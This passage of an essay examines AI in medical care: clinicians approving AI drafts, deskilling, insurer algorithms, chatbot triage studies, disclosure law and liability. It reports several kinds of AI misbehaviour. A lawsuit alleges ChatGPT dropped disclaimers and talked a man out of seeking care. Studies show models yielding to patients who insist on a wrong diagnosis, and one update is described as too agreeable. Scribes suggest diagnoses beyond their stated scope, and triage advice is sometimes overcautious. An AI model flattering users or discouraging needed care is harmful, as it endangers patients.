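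### Drafts that are easy to approve

AI Consult prompts clinicians to reconsider their own work. When a tool drafts replies to patients or writes up consultations, clinicians have to approve text they didn't write, and the quickest way to finish is to accept the draft.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care physicians were given a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained deliberate errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, a correction rate of about 25% to 35%. They sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Because more physicians missed each error than sent the draft unedited, some must have changed the wording but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as proof of careful review would wrongly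 count those replies as carefully reviewed.

The simulation was small and no real patient was waiting for an answer. In real inboxes, physicians do seem to read the drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) found that physicians at the University of California San Diego spent about a fifth longer reading messages once they had drafts, wrote longer replies and saved no time replying. The longer reading time is reassuring about their diligence, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught, and the lack of time savings removes the main reason for buying the tool.

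Ambient scribes produce far more text to check. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians label nearly 13,000 sentences in LLM-written notes. About 1.5% of the sentences contained something the consultation did not support, and the LLM left out about 3.5% of the relevant content. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells a scribe, and the figures combine results from better and worse versions of the software. At a rate of 1.5%, a doctor who signs twenty notes of thirty sentences each day would have to find about nine unsupported sentences among 600. Omissions are harder to catch, because she has to remember what the note leaves out.

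Some scribes also do more than take notes. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes a report by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medical device regulator. Vendors told the TGA that their scribes only summarise consultations, but users reported that the scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned. A doctor who believes she is only checking a transcript may let such a suggestion through unnoticed. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the agency spent a year talking with vendors, found scope creep and inadequate monitoring in some products, and has now moved to enforcement.

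### When the schedule has already spent the savings

The 2025 study of AI Consult gives a rough estimate of how much time checking takes. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 3.4 minutes longer on each patient, about 26% more. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the software ran many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it dealing with the alerts. The extra time doesn't explain the whole benefit, because clinicians with the tool also made fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it in visits of the same length.

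If Penda's managers had expected the AI to shorten each visit by 10% and had booked patients accordingly, clinicians would have had 11.7 minutes per patient. Those who used the tool were taking 16.4 minutes, so they could have kept to the schedule only by acknowledging the red pop-ups and moving on. Njeri's team may already see five or six patients an hour, or one every 10 to 12 minutes. In the 2026 trial, where visits were that short in both groups, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, though the trial didn't test whether lack of time was the reason.

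Many people hope that AI will let clinicians see more patients. Jonathan Chen, a physician and data scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that a future tool could free up time for this by drafting notes for clinicians to edit. In a region with about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, seeing more patients could do more good than slightly better notes. But the hospital has to measure the time saved when clinicians check the drafts properly, because measuring how fast they sign would include time saved by not reading.

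### Do clinicians lose their skills?

Clinicians can catch the software's errors only if they can still do the work without it. Deskilling is the loss of that ability after a period of working with AI, and the best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and software can mark possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

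Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training can't explain the drop.

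The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, which is a serious weakness. Other changes that winter, such as in the kinds of patients referred or the doctors' workload, could also have lowered the rate. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Randomised trials usually find that the software raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If so, the true loss of skill was smaller than six percentage points, although the doctors could also have become less attentive both with and without the software.

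Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out. That would still harm a patient examined without the software, but it might be much quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell.

Later evidence has not settled whether clinicians' unaided skill declines when they use AI. Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still relies on the Polish study for the claim that it does, and classes it as a signal from a single study open to confounding. The Penda data point the other way. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the software's first check of any field was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among clinicians without it. Those with AI Consult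 were apparently learning to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, which Korom and colleagues call a training effect. However, they may partly have learned how to write notes that avoid a red result, and nobody tested them with the software switched off.

The colonoscopy software points out growths while the doctor is still looking, so she can let it search for her, whereas AI Consult responds only after the clinician has written something down. The first design could plausibly weaken a skill and the second exercise it, but no study has compared the two.

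### nH Predict and the one per cent target

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool, so the same company both supplied and used it. The software bases its estimate on a comparison of the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with records of about six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth says the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". The company describes the prediction as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what the patient may need, and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

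In 2023, the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's prediction, and later within 1%. Applied to a single 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Employees said that those who departed from the prediction risked discipline or dismissal. If this is right, the staff were formally allowed to disagree with the software but had almost no freedom to do so in practice.

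In November 2023, the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the insurer used the nH Predict algorithm to override the judgement of patients' own doctors, knowing that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients would appeal. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care although, the complaint alleges, he still needed it. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until his death.

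The 90% figure isn't the tool's error rate, because people presumably appeal when they have a strong case. But an insurer learns about its mistakes mainly from appeals, so if hardly anyone appeals, even a reviewer who is often wrong is rarely corrected. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but the figures don't separate the effect of nH Predict from that of other changes in how the company reviewed claims.

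In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, finding that federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could decide, without interpreting Medicare's rules, whether the company had kept that promise. The ruling let the case move to discovery, in which the plaintiffs can demand documents showing how staff used the prediction. It did not decide whether the allegations were true.

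Penda and naviHealth both measured how often staff departed from the software, and staff at both had reason to do so less often. Penda's managers also reviewed the quality of the alerts and had outside physicians judge the resulting care, whereas naviHealth, by STAT's account, set its target as if the prediction were the right answer.

Insurers can also reduce review to a formality with much simpler software. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another US insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system that sorted them in bulk. The doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said the system used simple matching, not AI, to speed up payment for common tests.

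### Who checks after launch?

Individual clinicians rarely notice when a tool performs badly across a hospital. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that outside researchers tested on a hospital's records. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the sepsis patient the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians had been receiving its alerts, but nobody had recognised the scale of the problem from routine use. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses the same model, made by the records company Epic, among cases where responsibility for monitoring and correcting a tool was unclear or nobody exercised it consistently.

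*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's blog post that circulated in November 2026, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The post does not name the review, which makes the finding hard to check. Its title also goes further than the finding, because a hospital may have oversight that the study of its deployment didn't report. Researchers often publish before long-term monitoring has produced anything to report. The 12 studies can support the narrower claim that people who publish on deployments rarely explain who will monitor the tool after launch.

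Monitoring matters more when a device launches with little evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed evidence for some devices, and not every imaging tool needs a mortality trial. Even so, routine use is the first large test of whether most of these products help patients.

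*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, recommends tracking an AI tool's accuracy, both overall and in subgroups of patients, along with missing data and how often clinicians override the tool. The override rate is hard to interpret alone because a fall may mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped reading its output. A hospital can tell these apart only by having someone review a sample of cases in which the clinician agreed with the tool.

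Disagreements between clinicians and AI are also useful. An English hospital trust that introduced fracture-detection software studied the cases where they disagreed. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how staff turned recurring problems from this and other projects, including gaps in monitoring, into a checklist for future purchases. The trust has used the checklist on later projects but has not validated it independently.

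Penda did more than most to oversee its AI tool. Its managers could see the inputs, alerts and final records for over 8,000 model calls a day, and they investigated every report of possible harm. During the 2025 study they found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three cases a clinician with access to the tool had not acted on an alert that might have prevented or reduced harm. One of the three patients, an infant with low oxygen, died. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so it could not establish whether the clinician had seen this one.

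No regulator required this monitoring. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Agweyu and colleagues argue in their safety study of the older version that continuous monitoring should be standard. They say it is unclear why developers and deployers would take on the burden unless someone requires them to.

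## How much control do patients have?

A patient who asks a chatbot about his symptoms at home decides alone what to ask, what to believe and whether to see a doctor. This gives him more formal control than a patient in a clinic has, but he must judge the answers without medical training. Nobody reviews them for him, whereas Penda's managers could review every alert in their clinics. When a clinician or hospital uses the AI, a professional can judge its output for the patient, but the patient may not know that the software exists.

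### What people ask ChatGPT

OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. The number of people who ask it health questions each week grew from 230 million in January 2026 to more than 300 million in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* reports that, by the company's account, users regularly ask about symptoms, medications, treatment options and how to navigate the health system.

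Many people who use chatbots for health information are deciding whether they need a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about 13% of all US adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also describes a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five involved the user's own symptoms or condition, and questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening, when most clinics are closed.

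Since July, US users have been able to connect hospital records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) notes that people were already uploading their test results and that the new features formalised this. OpenAI first tried a separate space for health, but early users held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, for example to compare a new lab result with earlier ones or to go through the options a doctor has discussed.

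Users have some control over these records. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks permission before using them, unless the user chooses "always allow", and that it deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. Details already in a conversation stay there until the user deletes the conversation. But *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) explains that US health privacy law generally covers only healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Users may therefore expect confidentiality that the law doesn't give them.

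OpenAI can reasonably say that explaining a blood test is not diagnosis, but it is harder to argue that triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, isn't a medical judgement. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health products, told reporters in July that the company's GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when someone needs it. OpenAI is right to test this, since people will describe emergencies to ChatGPT whatever its stated purpose, but advertising the result encourages them to rely on ChatGPT.

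### How good is the triage advice?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of ChatGPT Health that OpenAI launched in January. The researchers wrote each of 30 scenarios twice, once with symptoms only and once with added findings such as lab results. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses in all. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

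In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to wait 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%). The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, each about an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 responses that advised waiting. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. It was overcautious with minor problems, telling 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none to the emergency department.

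Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same cases to six leading LLMs. They could not include ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers that fell short of "emergency department now" depended on the format:

| How the researchers asked | Answers below "emergency department now" |
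|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 17% |
| Patient's own words, one-letter answer | 21% |
| Patient's own words, free-text answer | 50% |

All the free-text answers that counted as misses included advice to see someone soon, typically the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared. A physician who reviewed a sample did not agree that the asthma case was clearly an emergency. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT fails people in real emergencies. The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT's advice is safe either, because it tested other configurations and allowed only one message per case.

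About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on information the model didn't have, such as whether the patient's blood glucose was above a certain level. This is sensible advice for someone with a glucose meter, but it leaves the last step of triage to the patient, and some signs are hard for patients to judge. If ChatGPT's advice to the breathless man was to go to hospital "if you seem to be getting worse", he would have to assess himself, and he could easily miss a gradual decline over a month.

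The alternative to a chatbot is often another website rather than a doctor. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the UK's health advice service. Both chatbots recommended the emergency department for all five emergency cases. The NHS tool did so for four, and recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, a form of glaucoma that can quickly cause blindness. Five cases are too few to rank the tools, but they give no reason to think people would be safer with the NHS tool.

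Patients can also push a chatbot towards the answer they expect. In Ramaswamy's borderline cases, statements from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, though nearly all of the recommendations stayed within acceptable limits. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, and the older GPT-3.5's fell from 64% to 25%. Both models are now out of date, and the simulated patients were more stubborn than most people. Still, patients who tell a chatbot which diagnosis they suspect may not get an independent second opinion.

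### What people do with the advice

Good answers from an AI don't guarantee that patients will make good decisions. The best-known evidence comes from a University of Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three LLMs released in spring 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

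On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. People who used the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 45%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and had trouble picking the right suggestion from several.

The trial's models are now more than two years old, and its participants were acting out someone else's illness. Newer models may be better at getting missing details from patients. In Fraile Navarro's test, 37% of free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient. But better medical knowledge alone may not close the gap, because even in 2024 the models contained far more of it than users managed to get from them.

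Studies of tools built for triage are more encouraging. Xi (2026), in the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues in which one such tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, reports that the tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17% of cases and that no study attributed a serious adverse event to them.

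The review also shows that patients don't always follow the tool's advice. In one study, 53% of patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or felt better, but others may have ignored good advice. In another study, 60% of people whom the tool advised to seek more urgent care than they needed intended to go. The freedom to reject advice protects patients only if the advice they reject is wrong, and they have less basis for judging that than clinicians do.

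### Do disclaimers help?

Chatbots now warn people that they are not doctors much less often than they used to. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested successive generations of LLMs on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. These figures exclude the general notices that some apps display around the answers.

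There is much less evidence on whether disclaimers change what people do. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues found that participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers and were inclined to follow them. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2026), warn that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy. A disclaimer might reduce this trust, but neither the finding nor the warning shows that it would.

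A general disclaimer such as "Consult a professional" applies equally to good and bad answers, so it can't help patients tell them apart, and they may learn to skip it. A warning is more useful if it includes the sign to watch for and where to go, but the software has to show it at the right moment. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health did this unreliably. In one case, a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking an overdose. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the version with symptoms only, but in none of the 16 responses to a version that added normal lab results.

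### The Winters lawsuit

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026, the day before the company opened its health service to the US public. He alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of seeking care before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has yet tested it.

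Winters began using GPT-4o in June 2024, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. By then he had spent two years seeing doctors who, according to the complaint, largely dismissed his symptoms. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT told him when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a provider. Over the following months he asked more personal questions and uploaded lab results and X-rays. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave disclaimers less often as the conversations grew longer, and it began to offer treatment plans.

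In mid-2025 Winters had dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and that his condition would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. When he mentioned a tender groin, it allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous". He collapsed on 13 July. His doctors said his immobility had probably caused his blood clots. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also reports an allegation that ChatGPT later urged him to skip the rehabilitation his doctors recommended.

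A man suing OpenAI seeks damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also wants the court to halt ChatGPT's health service until independent auditors have verified its safety. One of his claims is that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence.

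OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem and could keep useful tools from people. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February 2026, after withdrawing a 2025 update that made the model too agreeable. OpenAI gave a similar reply to a May lawsuit over a fatal overdose, saying the conversations were with a version no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

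OpenAI has a point about the wider causes, since Winters turned to ChatGPT after doctors had failed to help him, and relatives were urging him to get care. But if the complaint is accurate, these circumstances also weakened the standard disclaimer. A man who feels that doctors have dismissed him has little reason to act on a reminder to see one, particularly if the same chatbot offers him a detailed plan for staying at home. One case cannot show how often this happens among 300 million users.

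### What patients gain

Many people ask a chatbot about their health because they can't easily ask anyone else. Alexander pointed out that the average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that many people lack timely care. OpenAI reported in January that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. A person with no insurance who asks ChatGPT about a rash at midnight isn't giving up a doctor's judgement, because no doctor is available.

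People who do have a doctor can use a chatbot to prepare for appointments. The American Academy of Family Physicians' blog post *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* criticises ChatGPT's triage but accepts that chatbots can help translate jargon, summarise test results and draw up questions. One of OpenAI's early testers used ChatGPT to turn scattered records into a timeline for his physical therapist. Preparing this way gives patients more control over their care, because they can describe their problems better and ask why the doctor prefers one treatment.

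A second opinion can also correct a doctor's mistake. If the heart failure patient's doctor overlooked a possible clot, ChatGPT might prompt the patient to ask about it. He doesn't need to know whether the suggestion is right, since the doctor can check. Chatbots are probably safest when patients take the answers to someone who can examine them. The greatest risk is probably that an answer will persuade a patient not to go.

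The benefits may not reach the people who need them most. OpenAI gives paying users a stronger model for health questions than free users get. Liu and Liu warn of a "digital inverse care law", in which people with the greatest needs get the weaker tools. They also propose that chatbots make their role clear and let users consent separately to different uses of their data.

### Does the clinic have to tell the patient?

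Patients in a clinic often depend on the staff to tell them when AI is used in their care, whereas a patient who opens ChatGPT knows he is using it. Ordinary consent law requires a doctor to explain a treatment, its risks and the alternatives, but it doesn't clearly require her to mention software that helped her choose.

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills, or AI that reads a scan or suggests a drug to the doctor.

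The exemption for reviewed messages gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft, and it keeps patients from seeing a label on nearly every message. But it depends on reviewers catching errors, and each error planted in Biro's simulated inbox went unnoticed by most of the physicians. A physician who reads a draft and overlooks an error has still complied, so her patient receives the mistake without the label that might have made him question it.

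Texas requires broader disclosure. Since January 2026, providers there have had to tell patients when they use AI in relation to their care. The disclosure must come by the day of treatment, except in an emergency. Patients may therefore learn of the AI from a form in the waiting room, when they have little chance to ask about it or go elsewhere.

### Consent to recording

Patients have a stronger legal position with ambient scribes, because these tools record them. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it. Federal law and most states require the consent of only one participant, who can be the doctor.

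In November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. He alleges that his doctor used Abridge's AI scribe to record an appointment without asking him, and that the resulting note included a statement that he had agreed. If he is right, the doctor should have caught that error when reviewing the note.

Patients may be more likely to refuse an AI scribe when they are told more about it, so a high consent rate may mean that a clinic explains very little. Lawrence and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 100 patients for *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*. After a basic explanation of the scribe, 82% said they would consent, but only 55% would after a fuller explanation that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

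### European rights to review and explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. One exception is explicit consent, but a patient who consents can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" seems to exclude most clinical AI, because a doctor makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. A patient could argue by analogy that ultrasound software makes the decision if the clinic's doctors almost always accept its diagnosis. However, a court might not extend the ruling to medicine, and the patient would need figures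 on how often the doctors accept the software's diagnosis, which only the clinic is likely to have.

If a decision counts as automated, the patient can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone is not enough.

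The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a significant decision, even if a human made the decision. This right covers only the stand-alone uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and not AI medical devices, which include most diagnostic tools. Once these rules apply, a patient could demand an explanation of how AI ranked him in the emergency queue, but this right would not extend to how AI read his scan.

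### What patients say they want

*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), a survey of about 2,000 US adults by Platt and colleagues, found that 63% strongly agreed that they wanted to be notified when AI played a part in their care. Only about 5% did not want to be notified at all. Dullabh and colleagues, whose 20-member expert panel included patients, call for policies on transparency and consent, and for patients to help design the tools.

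Cavalier and colleagues (2025) studied how disclosure affects patient satisfaction at Duke University in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Participants slightly preferred replies that AI had drafted, but were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI had written them. Clinics may worry that disclosure will put patients off, but more than three-quarters of participants were satisfied either way. Honesty justifies this small loss of satisfaction, and a patient who knows that AI drafted a message has a reason to question an odd instruction.

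Patients can want to know how AI is used in their care without wanting a veto over it. A patient might be happy for software to check his scan and still want to know who will look at it afterwards. Surveys that measure only whether people are "comfortable" with AI can't distinguish the wish to know from the wish for a veto.

### Can a patient refuse?

Suppose the man with heart failure lives in California and would prefer his clinic not to use AI. His options differ for each tool:

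| Tool | Must someone tell him? | Can he refuse it? | How can he contest the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Yes, because it records him | Yes, the doctor can write the note | Ask the clinic to amend his record |
| Ultrasound software | No clear duty | Only if the clinic can scan without it | Ask a specialist to read the images |
| The doctor's decision support | No clear duty | He can refuse the drug, but hardly the search | Ask for her reasons or see another doctor |
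| Insurer's review software | Not necessarily for each request | No | Appeal, then seek independent review |

The patient can realistically refuse the AI scribe, though it may not feel that way if the doctor has 11 minutes for the visit and no longer expects to type. The ultrasound software is harder to avoid, because the machine may display its diagnosis whether or not he objects. He could decline the scan, but he would lose the test as well as the AI. He could avoid the insurer's software only by changing insurers, and the next one may use something similar.

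A patient's strongest right is to refuse the treatment itself. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would not let patients restrict a clinician's choice of tools. Their position is reasonable for a tool that works like a reference book, since nobody expects a doctor to ask permission before opening one. It is weaker for a tool that sends a recording of the patient to another company, or one whose conclusion the doctor will probably accept.

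Refusing AI can also leave a patient worse off, because the software may catch diseases that doctors miss. Care without AI may also get worse over time. A clinic that screens for diabetic eye disease with autonomous software may no longer have a specialist on site, so a patient who declines could wait weeks for a referral. If the Polish colonoscopy study is right about deskilling, doctors who are used to AI may miss more when they work without it. A hospital that promises an opt-out therefore has to keep enough staff who are practiced at providing the care without AI.

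A right to a fresh human opinion may be more useful than a right to refuse when a hospital can't switch a tool off for one patient. The man could ask for a cardiologist to read his scan before seeing the software's diagnosis, so that he gets an independent judgement and keeps the benefit of the tool. He would need to know that the software was involved, and someone would have to pay for the cardiologist's time. He would also have to request the reading, and if the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case are right, very few patients challenge a decision.

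## Who is held responsible when AI-assisted care goes wrong?

When a patient challenges a decision, the vendor's statement that the clinician decides can become a legal argument. The vendor can argue that its software only supports the clinician, so she made the decision and should answer for it. Patients can sue vendors, and some have, but suing the doctor is usually easier. Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* quotes Soroush Saghafian, a Harvard researcher who develops AI for cancer treatment, who goes too far in saying that physicians will have to deal with the lawsuits because nobody can make AI developers liable for now.

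### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this way of distributing blame a "moral crumple zone". A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had abruptly disconnected and they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

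Tom Lawton and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in 2024, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb legal liability for an AI system's errors. Their term is narrower than Elish's, which covers any kind of blame. The argument has three premises: the clinician is answerable for the decision, she did not design the tool, and she often cannot check its output. If all three hold, she may have to pay for errors she had no real chance of preventing.

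Physicians believe the first premise. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten of them, one of whom said of prescribing with AI that "it's still 100% on me". The second premise is true of nearly every clinician, though a doctor who signs up for a chatbot herself has at least chosen it. The third applies more to the ultrasound software than to decision support that cites a guideline.

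Even if all three premises are true, the doctor will not necessarily be liable. A doctor is negligent only if she failed to take reasonable care, so she should win her case if she could not have caught the error. If the vendor wins too, the injured patient has nobody to claim against and bears the cost himself, which is a separate danger from the liability sink.

### One patient, two mistakes

Suppose the breathless man has a clot in his lung. The ultrasound software displays "heart failure", the doctor accepts it, and he collapses four days later. In the United States, his claims would fall mostly under state law, which varies, but in outline he would have to show the following:

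| Defendant | What the patient must show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Her care fell below that of a reasonably competent doctor, and this caused his injury | She had no reason to doubt the software |
| Clinic | Its employee was negligent, or the clinic was careless in choosing the software, training staff or passing on warnings | It bought a device that FDA had cleared and followed the instructions |
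| Vendor | The software was defective or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused his injury | The doctor made the decision |

The case against the doctor depends on what else she knew. If the patient's calf was swollen and she didn't test for a clot, relying on the software's answer is a poor excuse. If nothing pointed to a clot, a jury could find that she acted reasonably. All ten physicians interviewed worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could count as negligence.

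The clinic usually has to pay for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. The clinic itself may also be negligent. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from an insurance provider for nurses, describes a hypothetical patient whose readings are unusual after surgery. A monitoring tool misses his sepsis, and he dies. The presentation's questions include what the hospital had told nurses about the tool's performance, and whether it should have told them to use the tool only alongside their existing checks.

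The vendor is the hardest of the three to sue. The patient would need software experts and the vendor's test data. US courts have often treated software as a service or as information, to which product liability law doesn't apply, although some recent rulings have let product liability claims over apps proceed. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a medical device generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. Telling doctors to verify every output might help the vendor, but it is a weak defence if the vendor knew that the software failed with irregular heartbeats and didn't say so. Federal law also blocks most state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, but most AI devices reached the market by an easier route that generally doesn't give this protection.

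Now suppose the software correctly suggested a clot and the doctor dismissed it because the last ten such warnings had been false. The patient has a weak case against the vendor, since the software was right. He still has to show that a competent doctor would have ordered the test, but now his lawyer has a log of when the warning appeared and when the doctor closed it. One of the interviewed physicians worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting AI advice would affect liability.

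### What a licence can do for a vendor

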